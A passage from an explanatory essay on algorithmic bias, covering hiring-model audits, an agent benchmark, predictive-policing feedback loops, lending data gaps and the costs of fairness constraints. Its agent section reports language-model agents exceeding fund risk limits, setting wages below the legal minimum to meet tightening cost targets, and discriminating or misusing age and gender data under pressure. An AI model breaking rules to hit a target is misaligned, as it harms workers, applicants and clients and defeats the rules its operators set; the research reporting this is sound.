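Removing names is not enough to prevent discrimination either. The researchers added membership of an alumni group to anonymous résumés, from either a historically Black college, such as Morehouse, or a mostly White university, such as Emory. The models favoured the candidates from the Black colleges. The colleges' reputations could also have affected the decisions, but the gap shrank when the researchers interfered with the models' internal representation of race, which suggests that race was at least part of the reason.

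That intervention works on the long lists of numbers that a model computes as it reads. The researchers averaged these numbers over texts about White people and over texts about Black people, and took the difference between the averages as the "direction" that represents race. For each new résumé, they measured how far its numbers lay along this direction and moved them to the midpoint. If White candidates averaged 4 on this scale and Black candidates 6, every candidate would be set to 5. In symbols, if *v* is the model's list of numbers, *u* the direction (with length 1) and *b* the midpoint, the new list is

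*v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*) × *u*

The researchers did the same for gender. This kept the gaps below 2.5 points in every setting they tried. The method lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. It requires access to a model's internal workings, so an employer that rents a commercial model over the internet would usually need the developer to apply it.

### Agents with a cost or profit goal

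Some language models now act as agents, carrying out tasks with software tools instead of only writing answers. A company can give such an agent a performance target, such as a limit on labour costs. ("Target" here means a goal the agent must reach, not an outcome that a model learns to predict.) An agent with a performance target is much closer to a system that maximises profit.

*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) presents EconSafeBench, a test made up of 828 invented cases. The test puts an AI agent in charge of decisions such as trades, loan rates, wages and delivery fees, and records what it does with its tools. The cases cover broken rules, deception, misuse of private data and discrimination. In some cases the agent has only its own goal, while in others the user asks it to break a rule, or another character, such as a manager or a client, pushes it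 to.

Across all the discrimination cases, the share of executed actions that were discriminatory ranged from 0% to 57% among the eight models. These figures combine all three situations, so they don't measure the effect of pursuing profit. The paper's appendix reports each situation separately. The first kind of case in the table concerns pay for two matched engineers, a man and a woman, when the agent has to cut costs. The second concerns two loan applicants with identical finances in different types of city.

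| Model | All discrimination cases | Unequal pay, own goal only | Unequal pay, user asks | Unequal loan rates, own goal only | Unequal loan rates, user asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1% | 0% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 25% | 0% | 69% | 0% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 29% | 2% | 94% | 17% | 35% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 29% | 6% | 79% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 29% | 0% | 42% | 0% | 17% |
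| o3-mini | 39% | 2% | 77% | 0% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57% | 0% | 75% | 44% | 100% |

No model paid the two engineers unequally in more than 6% of its actions when it had only a cost goal. There are about 16 cases for each combination of situation and rule, and each model ran them three times, so a rate of 2% may be a single action. Most of the discrimination happened because a user or another character pushed for it. This is still a serious failing, since a prejudiced manager could use six of these eight models to underpay women. But it is a failure to refuse, and is little evidence of how optimisation affects discrimination.

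Two models did set unequal loan rates without any such pressure, in 17% and 44% of their actions. Even this is weak evidence of a profit motive, because the software had already suggested different rates for the two cities and the agent had to approve or correct them. An agent may have approved the suggestions without checking them properly, rather than to increase profit.

The low rates for unequal pay offer limited reassurance, because the agents had little to gain from discriminating in these cases. Paying a woman less than an identical man saves no more than paying the man less. Discrimination becomes profitable when groups differ in a way that matters to the company, as when a lender charges more to people who don't compare offers. EconSafeBench includes similar cases, in which a platform can charge different prices to customers who often use discount codes. But in all of them a user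 or another character applies pressure, so the benchmark doesn't test what an agent would do if left to find the opportunity itself.

Agents also used protected traits in ways the discrimination figures leave out. In one set of cases, an agent had to review three salary offers within a fixed budget, using files that included each candidate's age and gender. The eight models improperly used such details in 38% to 64% of their actions, without being asked to. Ling and colleagues count this as a privacy violation and do not report whether it changed anyone's pay.

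### Breaking rules to meet a rising target

A performance goal led agents to break other rules. Across all four kinds of violation, 10% to 30% of the models' actions broke a rule when they had only a performance goal. The clearest example was the rule that fund managers may not put more than a set share of a fund into one risky asset. All eight models kept to this limit every time a user asked them to exceed it, but two exceeded it in more than 90% of their actions when they had only a target for returns. Training models to refuse improper requests may therefore do little to prevent violations that no user requests.

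Ling and colleagues also ran some agents for 30 rounds and made the target harder to meet every ten rounds. In one scenario, the agent set wages and had to keep labour costs down to a benchmark. In the last ten rounds, the benchmark fell to 2,200 yuan a month, below the legal minimum wage of 2,320. Five of the eight models then set illegal wages, in 47% to 100% of their decisions. No model did so in a comparison run where the benchmark stayed at its original level.

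Because of the comparison run, this is strong evidence that the target caused the violations. The 30-round tests covered only numerical rules such as minimum wages, so no such comparison exists for discrimination. It is reasonable to suspect that an agent that pays illegally low wages to meet a target would also underpay one group if that helped, but this benchmark does not test that.

### Biases that begin during the task

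An agent can also develop a preference between groups it previously knew nothing about. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, had language models repeatedly assign members of invented groups to jobs, with feedback on each outcome. Although the groups did not differ in ability, the models sorted them into different jobs, more than human participants did.

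Suppose, for example, that everyone in two groups has a 90% chance of doing well in either of two jobs. An agent tries someone from group A in the first job and someone from group B in the second, and there is an 81% chance that both do well. If both do well and the agent repeats what worked, it keeps placing group A in the first job and group B in the second. It never learns that the opposite arrangement would have worked equally well, and this doesn't lower its expected success rate, which is 90% either way.

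Wu and colleagues linked the bias to this trade-off between repeating what has worked and trying something new, and found that the bias was worse in newer and larger models. The groups were invented, so the models could not have learned the bias from web text. This makes the experiment a better test of the effect of optimisation than the résumé audits, though it resembles a game more than a real hiring process.

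Ryan Liu, one of the researchers, said that telling the models to be fair changed little, but changing their objective by promising a bonus for diverse hiring made them far less biased. The hiring model described earlier avoided the same problem by rewarding exploration, giving extra credit to candidates it was uncertain about.

### Human reviewers who follow biased advice

Many employers rely on staff to catch a model's mistakes. In one survey, 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues ran an experiment to test how well such review works.

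They recruited 528 people online and analysed 1,526 hiring decisions. In each, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two of the candidates were White men, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men with equally good résumés, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. With four good candidates and three places, the participant had to choose either more White candidates or more of the others. The participants first chose without help and then with recommendations that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had in fact fixed how biased these were. The results for well-paid jobs were as follows:

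| Recommendations | Share of recommendations favouring White candidates | Share of participants' choices favouring White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards the others | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards the others | 0% | 9% |

Participants showed almost no racial preference on their own, but they copied a moderately biased system almost exactly. Kyra Wilson, who led the study, said that unless the bias was obvious, people were "perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases". Even when the bias was severe, with the system recommending every White candidate and nobody else, people still followed it about 90% of the time.

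The 90% is the share of choices in which White candidates were the majority, not the share of chosen candidates who were White. By simple arithmetic, under severe bias towards White candidates, a qualified White candidate had about a 95% chance of an interview and an equally qualified candidate from another group about 55%, a ratio of 0.58. Under moderate bias, the ratio was 0.71. Both ratios are below the four-fifths threshold.

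The experiment tests how bias passes from a system to a person, not whether optimisation creates the bias. It also doesn't show how biased current chatbots are, because its moderate level of bias came from a different kind of language model. That kind converts a job description and a résumé into lists of numbers and ranks candidates by how closely the two match. The University of Washington reports that, in an earlier audit, three such models favoured White-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names only 11% of the time. These models don't answer questions, so they may have had little of the later training that seems to have changed chatbots' decisions. An employer buying a screening product may not know which kind of model it uses.

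The participants also had less reason to resist the advice than a real recruiter would. They were not hiring anyone, and because the four good candidates were equally qualified, following the advice never meant choosing a worse one. A recruiter who will work with the new employee might read more carefully. But recruiters are often short of time too, and the hospital doctors described earlier barely corrected the score they were given, even though patients' health was at stake.

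Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor changed their choices in response to them in some conditions. Wilson and colleagues also had some participants take a test of unconscious associations between race and status before choosing. This increased the selection of candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job by about 13%. None of the individual comparisons behind that figure was statistically significant, so the result supports studying such training further but not yet relying on it.

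## How decisions shape the data for later decisions

When recruiters follow a model's biased recommendations, their employer may use records of their choices to train its next model. Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue that this process makes the biases of language models grow from one generation to the next. They cite evidence that people copy a model's bias, but none that tracks the whole process, in which those people's choices go on to affect a later model.

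A feedback loop forms when a decision changes the data used for later decisions. The decision can affect which events an organisation records, whose outcomes it sees, who keeps using its service, or how people prepare for its next decision. Police patrols are the most studied case.

### Two ways to send a patrol

Suppose two districts have equal crime, but police have recorded 60 incidents in the first and 40 in the second. The police have one patrol, which records one incident a day wherever it goes. If it always goes to the district with more recorded incidents, it visits the first district every day. After 100 days, the first district has 160 recorded incidents and the second still has 40, so the first district's share of recorded incidents has risen from 60% to 80%.

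Now suppose the police choose a district at random each day, with each district's chance proportional to its number of records. After one day, the first district's expected count is 60.6 of the 101 records, which is still 60%. The same reasoning applies every day, so its expected share after 100 days is also 60%. On average, this rule preserves the old difference, whereas the first rule amplifies it because, like a hiring cut-off, it turns a modest lead into an all-or-nothing decision.

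### The urn model

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the random rule as drawing coloured balls from an urn. Each ball is a recorded incident, and its colour shows the district. Every day the police draw a ball, send the patrol to that district and put the ball back. If the patrol finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

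When the two districts have equal crime, each colour's share of the balls eventually settles at a level that depends on chance. This long-run share follows a beta distribution, a bell-like curve between 0 and 1 whose shape here depends only on the starting numbers of balls. Starting from 60 and 40, about 95% of runs would end with the first district's share between 50% and 69%. Starting from 6 and 4, the range would be 30% to 86%. The police never discover that the districts are equal, however long they collect data, because chance differences early on affect where they patrol later.

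The result is worse when crime rates differ. Ensign and colleagues prove that if a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one district and an 11% chance in the other, the second district's share of patrols approaches 100%. A split in proportion to crime would give it 52%.

This proof concerns the very long run. If both districts start with 50 records, the second would typically have about 70% of all records after a million incidents. The drift is much faster if old records expire, as they do in software that looks only at recent crime. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, and gave each record a 1% chance of disappearing after every round. Over 1,000 days, the simulation moved towards sending every patrol to the first area, although sending 57% there would have matched the crime rates.

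One correction is to discard some of the incidents that patrols find. After finding a crime, the police draw a district at random, using the same odds that assign patrols, and record the crime only if the draw picks the other district. If 90% of patrols go to one district, the police keep 10% of the incidents they find there and 90% of those they find in the other. If crime is equal, both districts then gain records at the same rate, since 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9. The same filter worked in simulations of PredPol, a commercial prediction program, without any change to the program.

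The filter works only if every district has some chance of a patrol, so it cannot correct the data of the police force that always goes where recorded crime is higher. It also works only if patrols find crime at its true rate. If officers record twice as many incidents per visit in one district for the same behaviour, the filtered data will still show twice as much crime there.

### Oakland's drug records

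Kristian Lum and William Isaac had already shown the problem with real police records in *To predict and serve?* (2016). They chose drug crime because drug use can be estimated from health surveys, without relying on police data. By that estimate, drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two clusters of largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods as elsewhere.

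Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on the city's drug records for every day of 2011. The algorithm borrows from models of earthquakes and their aftershocks. Each place has a constant background risk *μ*, and every recorded crime adds a further risk that fades with time:

predicted rate = *μ* + the sum of *θω*e^(−*ωs*) over past recorded crimes

Here *s* is the time since each crime, *θ* sets the size of the aftershock, and *ω* sets how quickly it fades. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar.

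That first result did not involve a feedback loop, because the predictions did not affect the records. To simulate one, Lum and Isaac added 20% to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent police, and fed the extra crimes back into the algorithm. Predicted crime in the targeted places then rose steadily relative to predicted crime elsewhere. The 20% was an assumption, so the simulation shows what happens if officers find more crime where they are sent, but doesn't test whether they do.

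Critics objected that PredPol used crime reports, not arrests, and did not predict drug crime. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that the Oakland data included reports that led to no arrest, and that reports are biased too because communities differ in how much crime they report. This answers the first objection better than the second, which still has some force. Burglary victims usually call the police themselves, so patrols affect burglary records less than they affect drug records.

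### Evidence from police forces

A randomised trial in Los Angeles tested predictions of burglary, car theft and theft from cars. Each day, officers in three police divisions received a map of 20 small target areas chosen by either an algorithm or a human analyst. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) found that the racial mix of arrests did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Arrests inside the target areas roughly doubled on algorithm days, but the areas the algorithm chose also had more crime.

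The trial suggests that the algorithm was no more biased than the analysts, who may have been biased themselves, but it provides little evidence about feedback loops. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* that the trial did not examine where police concentrate after long use. Its design would have hidden a slow build-up, since the algorithm's days and the analysts' days took place in the same divisions and added to the same crime records. R Street's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* notes that several of the researchers behind a 2015 paper on PredPol's field trials held a financial stake in the company.

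Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, comes closer to measuring a loop. In November 2019, an American police force serving over a million residents added two kinds of burglary to the list of crimes PredPol used, which changed the target areas. The software kept calculating target areas from the original list but didn't show them to officers, so Jabri could compare places officers were ordered to patrol with similar places they were no longer shown.

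Patrols reduced serious property and violent crime in the target areas by about 3 incidents per 1,000 area-shifts, or roughly 30%. Reports of gunfire rose by about 0.5 per 1,000, and there was weaker evidence that recorded traffic offences rose. Whether the loop raises or lowers an area's predicted risk therefore depends on the type of crime. If patrols deter burglary, recorded crime and predicted risk both fall, and the patrols move elsewhere. But recorded crime rises when patrols uncover offences that would otherwise go unrecorded, which keeps the patrols in the area.

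This force used gunfire reports as an input but not traffic offences. Because serious crime fell by more than gunfire reports rose, its feedback loop probably weakened itself overall. Racial gaps in some arrests still widened, so a program can worsen a disparity without a runaway loop. Arrests of White people for serious violent crime fell in the target areas without a comparable fall for Black people, and arrests of Black people in traffic incidents appeared to rise.

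*The Disparate Impact of Predictive Policing Software* (2021) describes an analysis by journalists at The Markup of a much larger set of real predictions, the 5.9 million that PredPol sent to dozens of American agencies. Race and income differed persistently between the neighbourhoods the software targeted and those it did not. But the reporters acknowledge in *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) that they could not establish whether officers went to the predicted locations, so their data cannot show a feedback loop.

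Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and found feedback loops both with PredPol and with older maps of crime hot spots. PredPol was fairer and more accurate on average over that period, but its bias grew faster. In some versions the bias was towards over-policing White neighbourhoods, so a result from Oakland may not hold in another city.

### Applicants who cannot prove the model wrong

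Police can visit a neglected district to check it, but a bank cannot find out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. When each model is trained on the results of earlier lending decisions, this selective labels problem makes some errors permanent. If a model rates a group as safer than it is, the bank lends to its members, sees the defaults and corrects the next model. But the bank refuses applicants from a group the model rates as riskier than it is, so it never collects the repayment data that would reveal the mistake.

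Bad luck alone can cause a group to be permanently excluded from lending. Suppose a bank lends only where the risk of default is below 20%, and many small groups of applicants have a true risk of 15%. The bank makes 20 trial loans to each group and permanently stops lending to any group in which more than 20% default. By chance, about 17% of these profitable groups will have five or more defaults and be excluded. With 100 trial loans per group, about 7% would be excluded. Groups with few past borrowers are therefore more likely to be permanently excluded, even if the bank has no prejudice against them.

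Hiring records, fraud checks and court records have the same gap. Ensign and colleagues note that court records show reoffending only among prisoners who are released. The remedy is to select some people whom the model would refuse, like the hiring models that try uncertain candidates. A bank that does this will lose money on some bad loans, so it has little reason to try if it cares only about this year's profit. Over many years, though, the good customers it finds may make up for those losses.

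### Users who leave

People can also drop out of the data by choice. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied services such as speech recognition, where a model that minimises average error may serve a small group badly. When some members of that group stop using the service, the next model has less data from the group and serves those who remain even worse.

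For each group, the update from one round to the next is

next users = current users × *ν*(*R*) + *b*

where *R* is the group's average loss (the size of the model's errors), *ν*(*R*) is the share of users who stay, which falls as *R* rises, and *b* is the number of new users. The developer then trains the next model to minimise the average loss over everyone who is using the service.

Numbers can illustrate one of the paper's examples. A model must give everybody the same answer, but the right answer is 1 for group A and −1 for group B. The loss is the squared distance from the right answer, and the share of each group that stays is e^(−loss). With 2,000 users in A and 1,000 in B, the answer with the lowest average loss is one third. The loss is 0.44 for A and 1.78 for B, so 64% of A's users stay but only 17% of B's. If 500 new people join each group in every round and the model's answer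 is recalculated each time, B's share of users falls from 33% to 27% after one round and to 21% after four.

Equal numbers do not protect a group either. If A and B start the same size, the best answer is 0 and both have the same loss, but Hashimoto and colleagues show that this balance is unstable. A small random difference moves the answer towards one group, and the difference then grows. In a simulation that began with 1,000 users in each of two groups, one group had almost no users left after 500 rounds.

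Their remedy, distributionally robust optimisation, trains the model for the worst plausible mix of users instead of the actual mix. In practice, the developer picks a threshold *η*, ignores every loss below it, and minimises the average of (loss − *η*)² over the rest. With *η* set at 1 in the example, group A's loss of 0.44 would be ignored, and the model would be trained only to reduce group B's loss. The method limits the loss of any group that makes up more than a chosen minimum share of users, even if the developer doesn't know who belongs to which group.

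The researchers tested the method on an autocomplete program, with 1,000 online participants who copied out tweets and rated the help they got. For tweets in African-American English, median satisfaction rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share willing to keep using the program rose from 70% to 85%. Both fell slightly for Standard American English. The researchers projected the long-run effect on user numbers from those answers, because nobody ran the service over several rounds.

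Hashimoto and colleagues call their method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice and admissions, because the people with the largest losses may not belong to groups that have suffered discrimination. Mislabelled data can also look like a neglected minority, and the method would then train the model to fit the wrong labels.

### Low expectations that come true

The economists Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury developed Arrow's idea of self-fulfilling beliefs in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (1993), which describes a loop that can persist even when every record is accurate. In their model, workers decide whether to pay for training, and employers then judge each worker by an imperfect test and by their own beliefs about the worker's group.

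Suppose a skilled job is worth 10,000 more to a worker than the alternative, and the cost of training is spread evenly between 0 and 10,000 across workers. On the test, 20% of trained workers get a clear pass and 80% get an unclear result, while 60% of untrained workers get a clear fail and 40% get an unclear result. An employer gains as much from hiring a trained worker as it loses from hiring an untrained one, so it hires anyone who is more likely than not to be trained.

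If employers expect 60% of a group to have trained, they put the chance that a worker with an unclear result is trained at 75%, so they hire that worker. A trained worker then always gets the job, and an untrained one gets it 40% of the time. Training raises a person's chances by 60 percentage points, which is worth 6,000, so the 60% of people whose training costs less than that will train. If employers expect only 20% to have trained, they put the chance after an unclear result at one in three and hire only workers with a clear pass. Training then raises a person's chances by 20 percentage points, which is worth 2,000, and 20% of people train.

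Both expectations are correct, even though the two groups have the same abilities and training costs. A profit-maximising AI system trained on perfect records would learn that the second group is less qualified, and an accuracy check would find no error. No employer can profitably break the pattern alone, because workers from the second group with unclear results would, on average, lose it money. The theoretical model does not show how much of any real gap arises this way, and it depends on employers being able to tell the groups apart, directly or through proxies.

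### One model at many firms

Many employers buy their screening software from the same few vendors. A rejection matters more as a result, because the next employer may not judge the applicant afresh. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 60% of the hundred largest American companies used tools from one of these vendors, HireVue, in May 2023.

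Researchers obtained four years of data from pymetrics, a vendor that scored job applicants on how they played online games. The data cover 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Pymetrics stored each person's results and reused them for any further application within 330 days, so one poor session could count against someone at several employers. It also had 42 models that each screened applicants for more than one employer.

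Of the people who applied to ten positions, the software recommended rejecting 4% from all ten. On average, it recommended rejecting 41.8% of applicants to a position, so if the ten decisions were independent, only about one person in 6,000 would be rejected from all ten, ignoring differences between positions. The researchers also calculated that if every model had assessed every applicant, each applicant would have been recommended at least once. People would have to make 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

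Separate recruiters who judged well would also reject some of the same weak candidates, so independence is a demanding standard. Bommasani and colleagues reply with data from the audit of 108 large companies described earlier, in which rejections looked independent. But the applicants in that audit were fictitious and gave recruiters less to agree on. The study also did not test whether the game scores predict job performance, so it cannot show how many of the repeated rejections were mistakes.

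The software also disadvantaged some racial groups repeatedly. Across all applications, it recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90 that satisfies the four-fifths rule. When the researchers examined each position separately, about 11% of the models they could test had an adverse impact on Black applicants, and 26% of applications from Black applicants went to these models. The vendor had tried to remove bias from every model.

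Shared data can have a similar effect even when firms use different models. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) found that training models on the same data reliably made them fail the same individuals more often. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) found such patterns among systems already in use, and the patterns mostly persisted when the systems improved.

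Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that shared models exclude more people from work. If two firms with one job each rank three candidates identically, the first hires the top candidate and the second hires the runner-up. One person is left without a job, as when the rankings differ. If the number of jobs is fixed, a shared model changes who is left out but not how many. Hedden and Raghavan accept a different objection, that several algorithms together draw on more information than one and are more likely to try unfamiliar candidates. Raghavan had earlier proved with Jon Kleinberg, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), that a shared algorithm can make firms' decisions worse overall even if it is more accurate for each firm alone.

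The argument about numbers is convincing for jobs but not for loans, because banks can lend to everyone who meets their standard. Suppose three banks each wrongly refuse 10% of reliable borrowers. If their mistakes are independent, all three will refuse one reliable borrower in 1,000, compared with 100 in 1,000 if they share a model. Sharing a model also makes the error harder to discover, because no other bank lends to these people and records that they repaid.

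### When loops fade

Bohdal, Hospedales and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness in AI and Its Long-Term Implications on Society*, describe this feedback with one number, the factor by which bias grows each time developers retrain a model on the results of earlier decisions. At a factor of 1.1, a 10-point gap would grow to 26 points after ten rounds, and at 0.9 it would shrink to 3.5. They assume the factor will usually exceed 1, because studies have found that models amplify bias, but it can fall below 1 under several conditions.

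One way to reduce this distortion is to use data that does not depend on the decisions. If residents' reports in the urn model match the true crime rates and count as much as what patrols discover, the formula of Ensign and colleagues gives the district with an 11% crime rate about 54% of the patrols. Its correct share is 52%, and without the reports it would get nearly all of them. Reports help less where people distrust the police. Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation of Bogotá in which software trained on victims' reports predicted too few hot spots in districts where victims rarely reported crimes.

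Better information about individuals weakens the loop that Coate and Loury described. If the test perfectly distinguished trained workers from untrained ones, employers would not need to rely on beliefs about groups, and both groups would have the same reason to train. The loop among users fades if one model can serve both groups well, because a change in the mix of users then has little effect on how well it serves either group. It can also fade if turnover is high, because newcomers keep restoring the balance.

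After an organisation breaks a loop, its old records lose their influence only gradually. If the police in the first example began to visit both districts equally often, the 60% share would fall to 55% after 100 days and 51% after 1,000. Deleting old records would speed this up, but only once patrols no longer follow the records. In the urn model, deleting them while the loop is still running makes the patrols concentrate faster.

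## What a fairness constraint does, what it costs and when the law requires one

An organisation can use a fairness constraint to limit a gap between groups directly. If it instead waits for a feedback loop to fade, the gap may last for years.

*It's complicated* (Meding, 2025) distinguishes three stages at which developers can act. They can alter the training data, as Amsterdam did when it reweighted its past cases. They can change the training itself so that it penalises group differences. Or they can leave the model alone and move the cut-offs afterwards. The last method is the easiest to analyse. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) proves that when scores are accurate, the best rule under a limit on selection rates has a separate cut-off for each group.

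### Putting a price on the gap

Suppose a lender wants the highest average profit per applicant, and a regulator says that the selection rate in group A may exceed the rate in group B by at most *d*. Write π_A and π_B for the two groups' shares of all applicants. The lender's problem is to

maximise π_A × (profit per applicant in A) + π_B × (profit per applicant in B)

subject to (selection rate in A) − (selection rate in B) ≤ *d*

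If the most profitable policy already meets the limit, nothing changes. Otherwise, the usual method is to have the lender maximise average profit minus a penalty of λ for each unit of the gap, and to raise λ until the gap shrinks to *d*.

The price changes the decision about each applicant. Take a pool of *N* people and an applicant from group A who would bring in an expected profit of *v*. Accepting this person adds *v*/*N* to average profit. It also raises group A's selection rate by 1/(π_A × *N*), since the group has π_A × *N* members, and the lender pays λ times that amount. Accepting someone from group B narrows the gap, so the lender receives the payment instead. The best policy is therefore to

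accept from group A if *v* > λ/π_A

accept from group B if *v* > −λ/π_B

The lender turns away some people in group A who would have been slightly profitable, and accepts some in group B on whom it expects a small loss. The smaller group's cut-off moves further, because a few decisions are enough to change its selection rate.

*Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng, 2022) derives the same kind of rule for a system that maximises accuracy. Both cut-offs start at a probability of one half and move in opposite directions, each by an amount inversely proportional to the group's share of the population. The developer can choose in advance how large a gap to allow. The problem is harder with more than two groups. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) solves it when the rates must be exactly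 equal, but not when a gap is allowed, because nobody knows beforehand which groups will reach the limit.

### The cost for two bell curves and one bank

In the earlier example of two bell curves, group B's average score was 0.2 standard deviations below group A's. A firm that sets group B's cut-off 0.2 standard deviations below group A's will select the same share of each group, wherever it puts group A's cut-off.

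Suppose the groups are the same size, and the expected profit from an applicant rises in a straight line with the score, reaching zero at 1.28 standard deviations above group A's average. Without a constraint, the firm selects 10% of group A and 6.9% of group B. To select the same share of each group with the least loss of profit, it raises group A's cut-off to 1.38, lowers group B's to 1.18 and selects 8.4% of each. Its profit falls by about 2%. If group B made up a fifth of the applicants, its cut-off would fall by 0.16 and group A's would rise by 0.04.

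The cost is low because the constraint affects only people close to the cut-off, and the firm gains or loses little on each of them. The loss grows faster than the gap between the averages. If the averages were 0.4 apart, the loss in this example would be about three and a half times as large.

The hypothetical bank loses more because its applicants fall into three levels of risk, and no level is close to breaking even. It lends to 80% of group A and 50% of group B. It could close the gap by lending to 300 more people in group B with a 40% risk of default, at an expected cost of 60,000. Refusing the 300 people in group A with a 15% risk costs only 15,000, so the bank does that. Its profit falls by 11%, from 135,000 to 120,000, and no more people in group B get loans than before.

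In the formula, λ is 25. At that value, the bank requires a profit of more than 50 on a loan in group A and would accept a loss of up to 50 on one in group B. But lending to the least risky applicants it refuses in group B would lose it 200 each, so it still refuses them. A limit on the gap does not determine who benefits, so a regulator who wants more lending to group B would have to require that separately.

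### Why the cost depends on the cause of the gap

The 2% loss in the bell-curve example depends on the scores being right. Suppose instead that the two groups are equally good, and the whole difference of 0.2 comes from a biased target, such as ratings by managers who undervalue group B. The same two changes to the cut-offs would then raise the firm's true profit by about 1.4%, because the people it newly accepts from group B are better than their scores suggest.

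The firm's own forecast would still show a 2% loss, because it would value applicants by the biased scores. A cost of fairness measured with the target that created the gap is therefore weak evidence against the constraint. To find the true cost, the firm would need a better measure of performance, which it could then use to train the model. Obermeyer's team trained the hospital score on a better measure and greatly reduced the racial disparity without any constraint.

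*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* supports the same point for lending. If a bank underestimates how reliably a disadvantaged group repays, it lends to too few people in that group, with or without a fairness constraint. A constraint therefore helps the group in more circumstances than it would if the bank's estimates were accurate.

### What researchers have measured

The lowest measured costs come from public programmes with a limited number of places. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four of them:

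- mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of going to jail in Johnson County, Kansas
- safety inspections of apartment buildings in San Jose, California
- support for 10,000 pupils at risk of dropping out of school in El Salvador
- help for 1,000 teachers' crowdfunding appeals that might otherwise fail

The researchers compared groups by recall, the share of people in need whom the programme selects. Before any correction, recall was 50% higher for white people than for others in the Kansas programme, and the gap reached 250% between groups of pupils in El Salvador. They then gave each group its own cut-off to equalise recall without changing the number of places. They set the cut-offs on one period's data and tested them on a later period.

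The correction greatly reduced the gaps in all four settings. Precision, the share of selected cases that needed help, changed by no more than one percentage point in any of them. The results were less stable for Hispanic people in Kansas, who made up only about 11% of each group of cases.

A likely reason the constraint did so little harm is that the models could not rank people finely. Someone just below the cut-off was about as likely to need help as someone just above it, so swapping them made little difference. Lenders and courts can lose more from a constraint, because some of their mistakes do much more damage than a wasted place on a programme.

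Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that fairness constraints had larger drawbacks in bail decisions. They used records of 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and trained a model to predict arrest for a violent crime within two years. They compared rules that each detained 30% of defendants. The table compares three constraints with a single cut-off for everyone.

| What the rule equalises between Black and white defendants | Share of detainees whom a single cut-off would have released | Estimated increase in violent crime by released defendants |
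|---|---|---|
| Detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Detention rates among people who would not commit a violent crime | 14% | 7% |
| Detention rates among people with similar numbers of past convictions | 10% | 4% |

*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* argues that such losses are partly an illusion, because models predict arrests, and police arrest some groups more readily than others. It forced a model trained on data from the COMPAS risk score to label Black people and others high-risk at nearly equal rates. Measured accuracy fell by 31% for Black people and 4.5% for everyone else. The number of Black people wrongly labelled high-risk fell from 63 to 2, but the number labelled low-risk who were then rearrested rose from 107 to 250. (The article defines its two kinds of error one way and interprets them another, and these figures follow its interpretation.)

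Rearrest is indeed a poor measure of crime. But no one can tell from arrest records how many of the 250 people had done nothing wrong, so the true harm is unknown and can't be assumed to be zero. The objection is probably weaker for the bail figures, which count only arrests for violent crime, because victims often report violence themselves, whereas many drug arrests depend on where police patrol.

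*Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (Fang, Chen and Ansell, 2026) measures how much rejected mortgage applicants would have to change, for example in income or debt, to get approved. It applies the fairness constraint to this measure rather than to approvals. If one applicant needs another $200 of income and an otherwise similar one needs $400, both count as rejections, but the first is closer to approval. In the study, rejected women needed larger changes than rejected men, even with models that met the standard fairness criteria.

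Penalising this difference during training cut it by more than half, with modest changes in predictions. A version that accounted for how one change causes others, such as higher income reducing a debt ratio, cut the difference by over 90% but reduced accuracy more. In both versions, the lender's risk-adjusted return on capital fell but stayed positive.

### COMPAS and the conflict between constraints

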